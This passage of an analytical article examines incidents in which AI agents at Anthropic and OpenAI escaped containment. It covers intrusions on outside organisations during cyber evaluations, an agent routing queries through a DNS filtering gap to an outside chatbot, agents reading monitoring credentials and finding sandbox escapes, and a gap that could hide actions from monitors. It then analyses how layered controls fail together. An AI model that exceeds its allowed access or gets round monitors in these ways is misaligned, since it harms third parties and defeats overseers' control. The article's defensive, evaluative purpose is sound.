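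Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the network boundary, which people left open, but Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that a model's ability to recognise a real target is no substitute for closing the connection.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July, roughly three months after the earliest one in April. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions. Random checks would probably have missed them too. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Testing a connection from one of the affected machines before the evaluation began could have revealed the problem in seconds.

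Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. It has promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also built a tool similar to OpenAI's system of timed alerts and pauses.

When a test permits internet access, the operator still has to define the limits of that access. OpenAI describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol used outside services in ways nobody had approved. The institute thinks it may have contributed to this by not telling the agents how they could use the internet.

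### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's new controls faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from biographical clues. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

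The first assumption was wrong. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses) and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The second assumption held, but detection alone didn't stop the run. The times below come from CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*.

| Control | What it did |
|---|---|
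| Web proxy | Blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot |
| DNS filtering | Let the agent's questions through, with the first reply at 9:50 |
| Monitor | Raised an alert of the highest priority at 10:02 |
| Automatic stop | Didn't work |
| Human reviewer | Acknowledged the alert within three minutes |
| Manual stop | Ended the run at 12:34 |

The harm was slight, since the agent sent only 19 questions through this route after its first attempts and never identified the person. But staff were unsure whether to stop the run, the same decision that had gone wrong in June. Under the August rule, they should have paused it by about 10:35 unless they could show the alert was false. A later review found other cases in which agents had reached outside through DNS without triggering an alert of the expected severity.

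OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this access, and limited DNS requests to a short list. It also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack the training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services through which they could escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

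OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new design as an offline world with several layers of isolation. The design reduces the need to decide which internet requests are safe, but the attacking agents' success suggests that more gaps may remain. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found a separate weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

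### When layers fail together

OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal. The benefit depends heavily on the word "independent".

Suppose two controls each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, the same as with one control.

Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a shared fault disables every control in 2% of attacks, and each control still misses 10% overall. In the other 98% of attacks, each must then miss (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%. If those remaining failures are independent, both controls miss an attack with probability

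0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 0.027.

| Number of controls | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, shared fault in 2% | Attacks missed, identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |

With the shared fault, a third control helps only a little. Halving the share of attacks affected by the fault, to 1%, would reduce the miss rate of two controls to 1.8%, which is lower than adding a third control would achieve. Even at a 1% miss rate, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

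Shared faults often come from the control plane, the software and accounts that administrators use to configure everything else. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for sensors used by the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder who can access both the systems and the tool that monitors them may be able to defeat two layers at once.

A single mistaken belief can have the same effect. Anthropic and Irregular could each have tested the connection or watched the logs, but both thought the machines were offline. That belief also went into Claude's instructions, so the model's judgement wasn't an independent check.

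Shared identities also make layers less independent. The shared credential on OpenAI's package service gave agents in separate containers access to the same storage, so the containers didn't isolate the agents from each other. The Cowork leak got past both the proxy and the server because neither checked whether the key belonged to the user.

The release agent's operator can look for such connections by asking, for each pair of controls, whether a single account, service or setting could disable both. If the same administrator login can edit the tool policy and register hashes, anyone who steals it can get around both controls. Letting only the build machine register hashes would separate them, provided that the login doesn't also control that machine. In September, OpenAI's layers were separate enough that the monitor caught what the DNS filtering missed.

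### What would settle the question

None of these failures refutes the principle of enforcing limits outside the model. Claude Code applied its check too late, Cowork's proxy checked the wrong thing, and Anthropic's test machines had no working network boundary. OpenAI's boundary was incomplete in July and September. But we can't tell from five episodes at two companies how often a well-built boundary fails, and three of them happened in training or testing environments, which differ from ordinary products.

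The public record is also incomplete. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but has published detailed accounts of only some incidents. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that it historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't have reported them.

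Better evidence would come from failure reports in a common format. For every control that should have applied, a report would state whether the action passed through it, what information the control received, what it decided, and whether anything enforced the decision. The report would also give the times of the first harmful action, the first alert and the intervention that stopped the harm. An outside investigator with access to the logs should confirm these entries and later check the repairs. Companies could leave out attack details that others might copy.

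The reports should include attacks that the controls stopped, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone. If most harmful actions never reached a control, developers should first close the routes around it. If the controls usually examined the actions and allowed them, the rules or the information they rely on need improvement. If alerts were correct but agents kept running, operators need a reliable automatic stop and clear authority to use it.

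Such records would also show whether controls fail independently. Investigators could compare the rate at which two controls miss the same attack with the product of their separate miss rates. They would need to replay attacks in a safe copy of the system with one control switched off at a time, because when a control blocks an attack in production, nobody learns whether the next one would have caught it.
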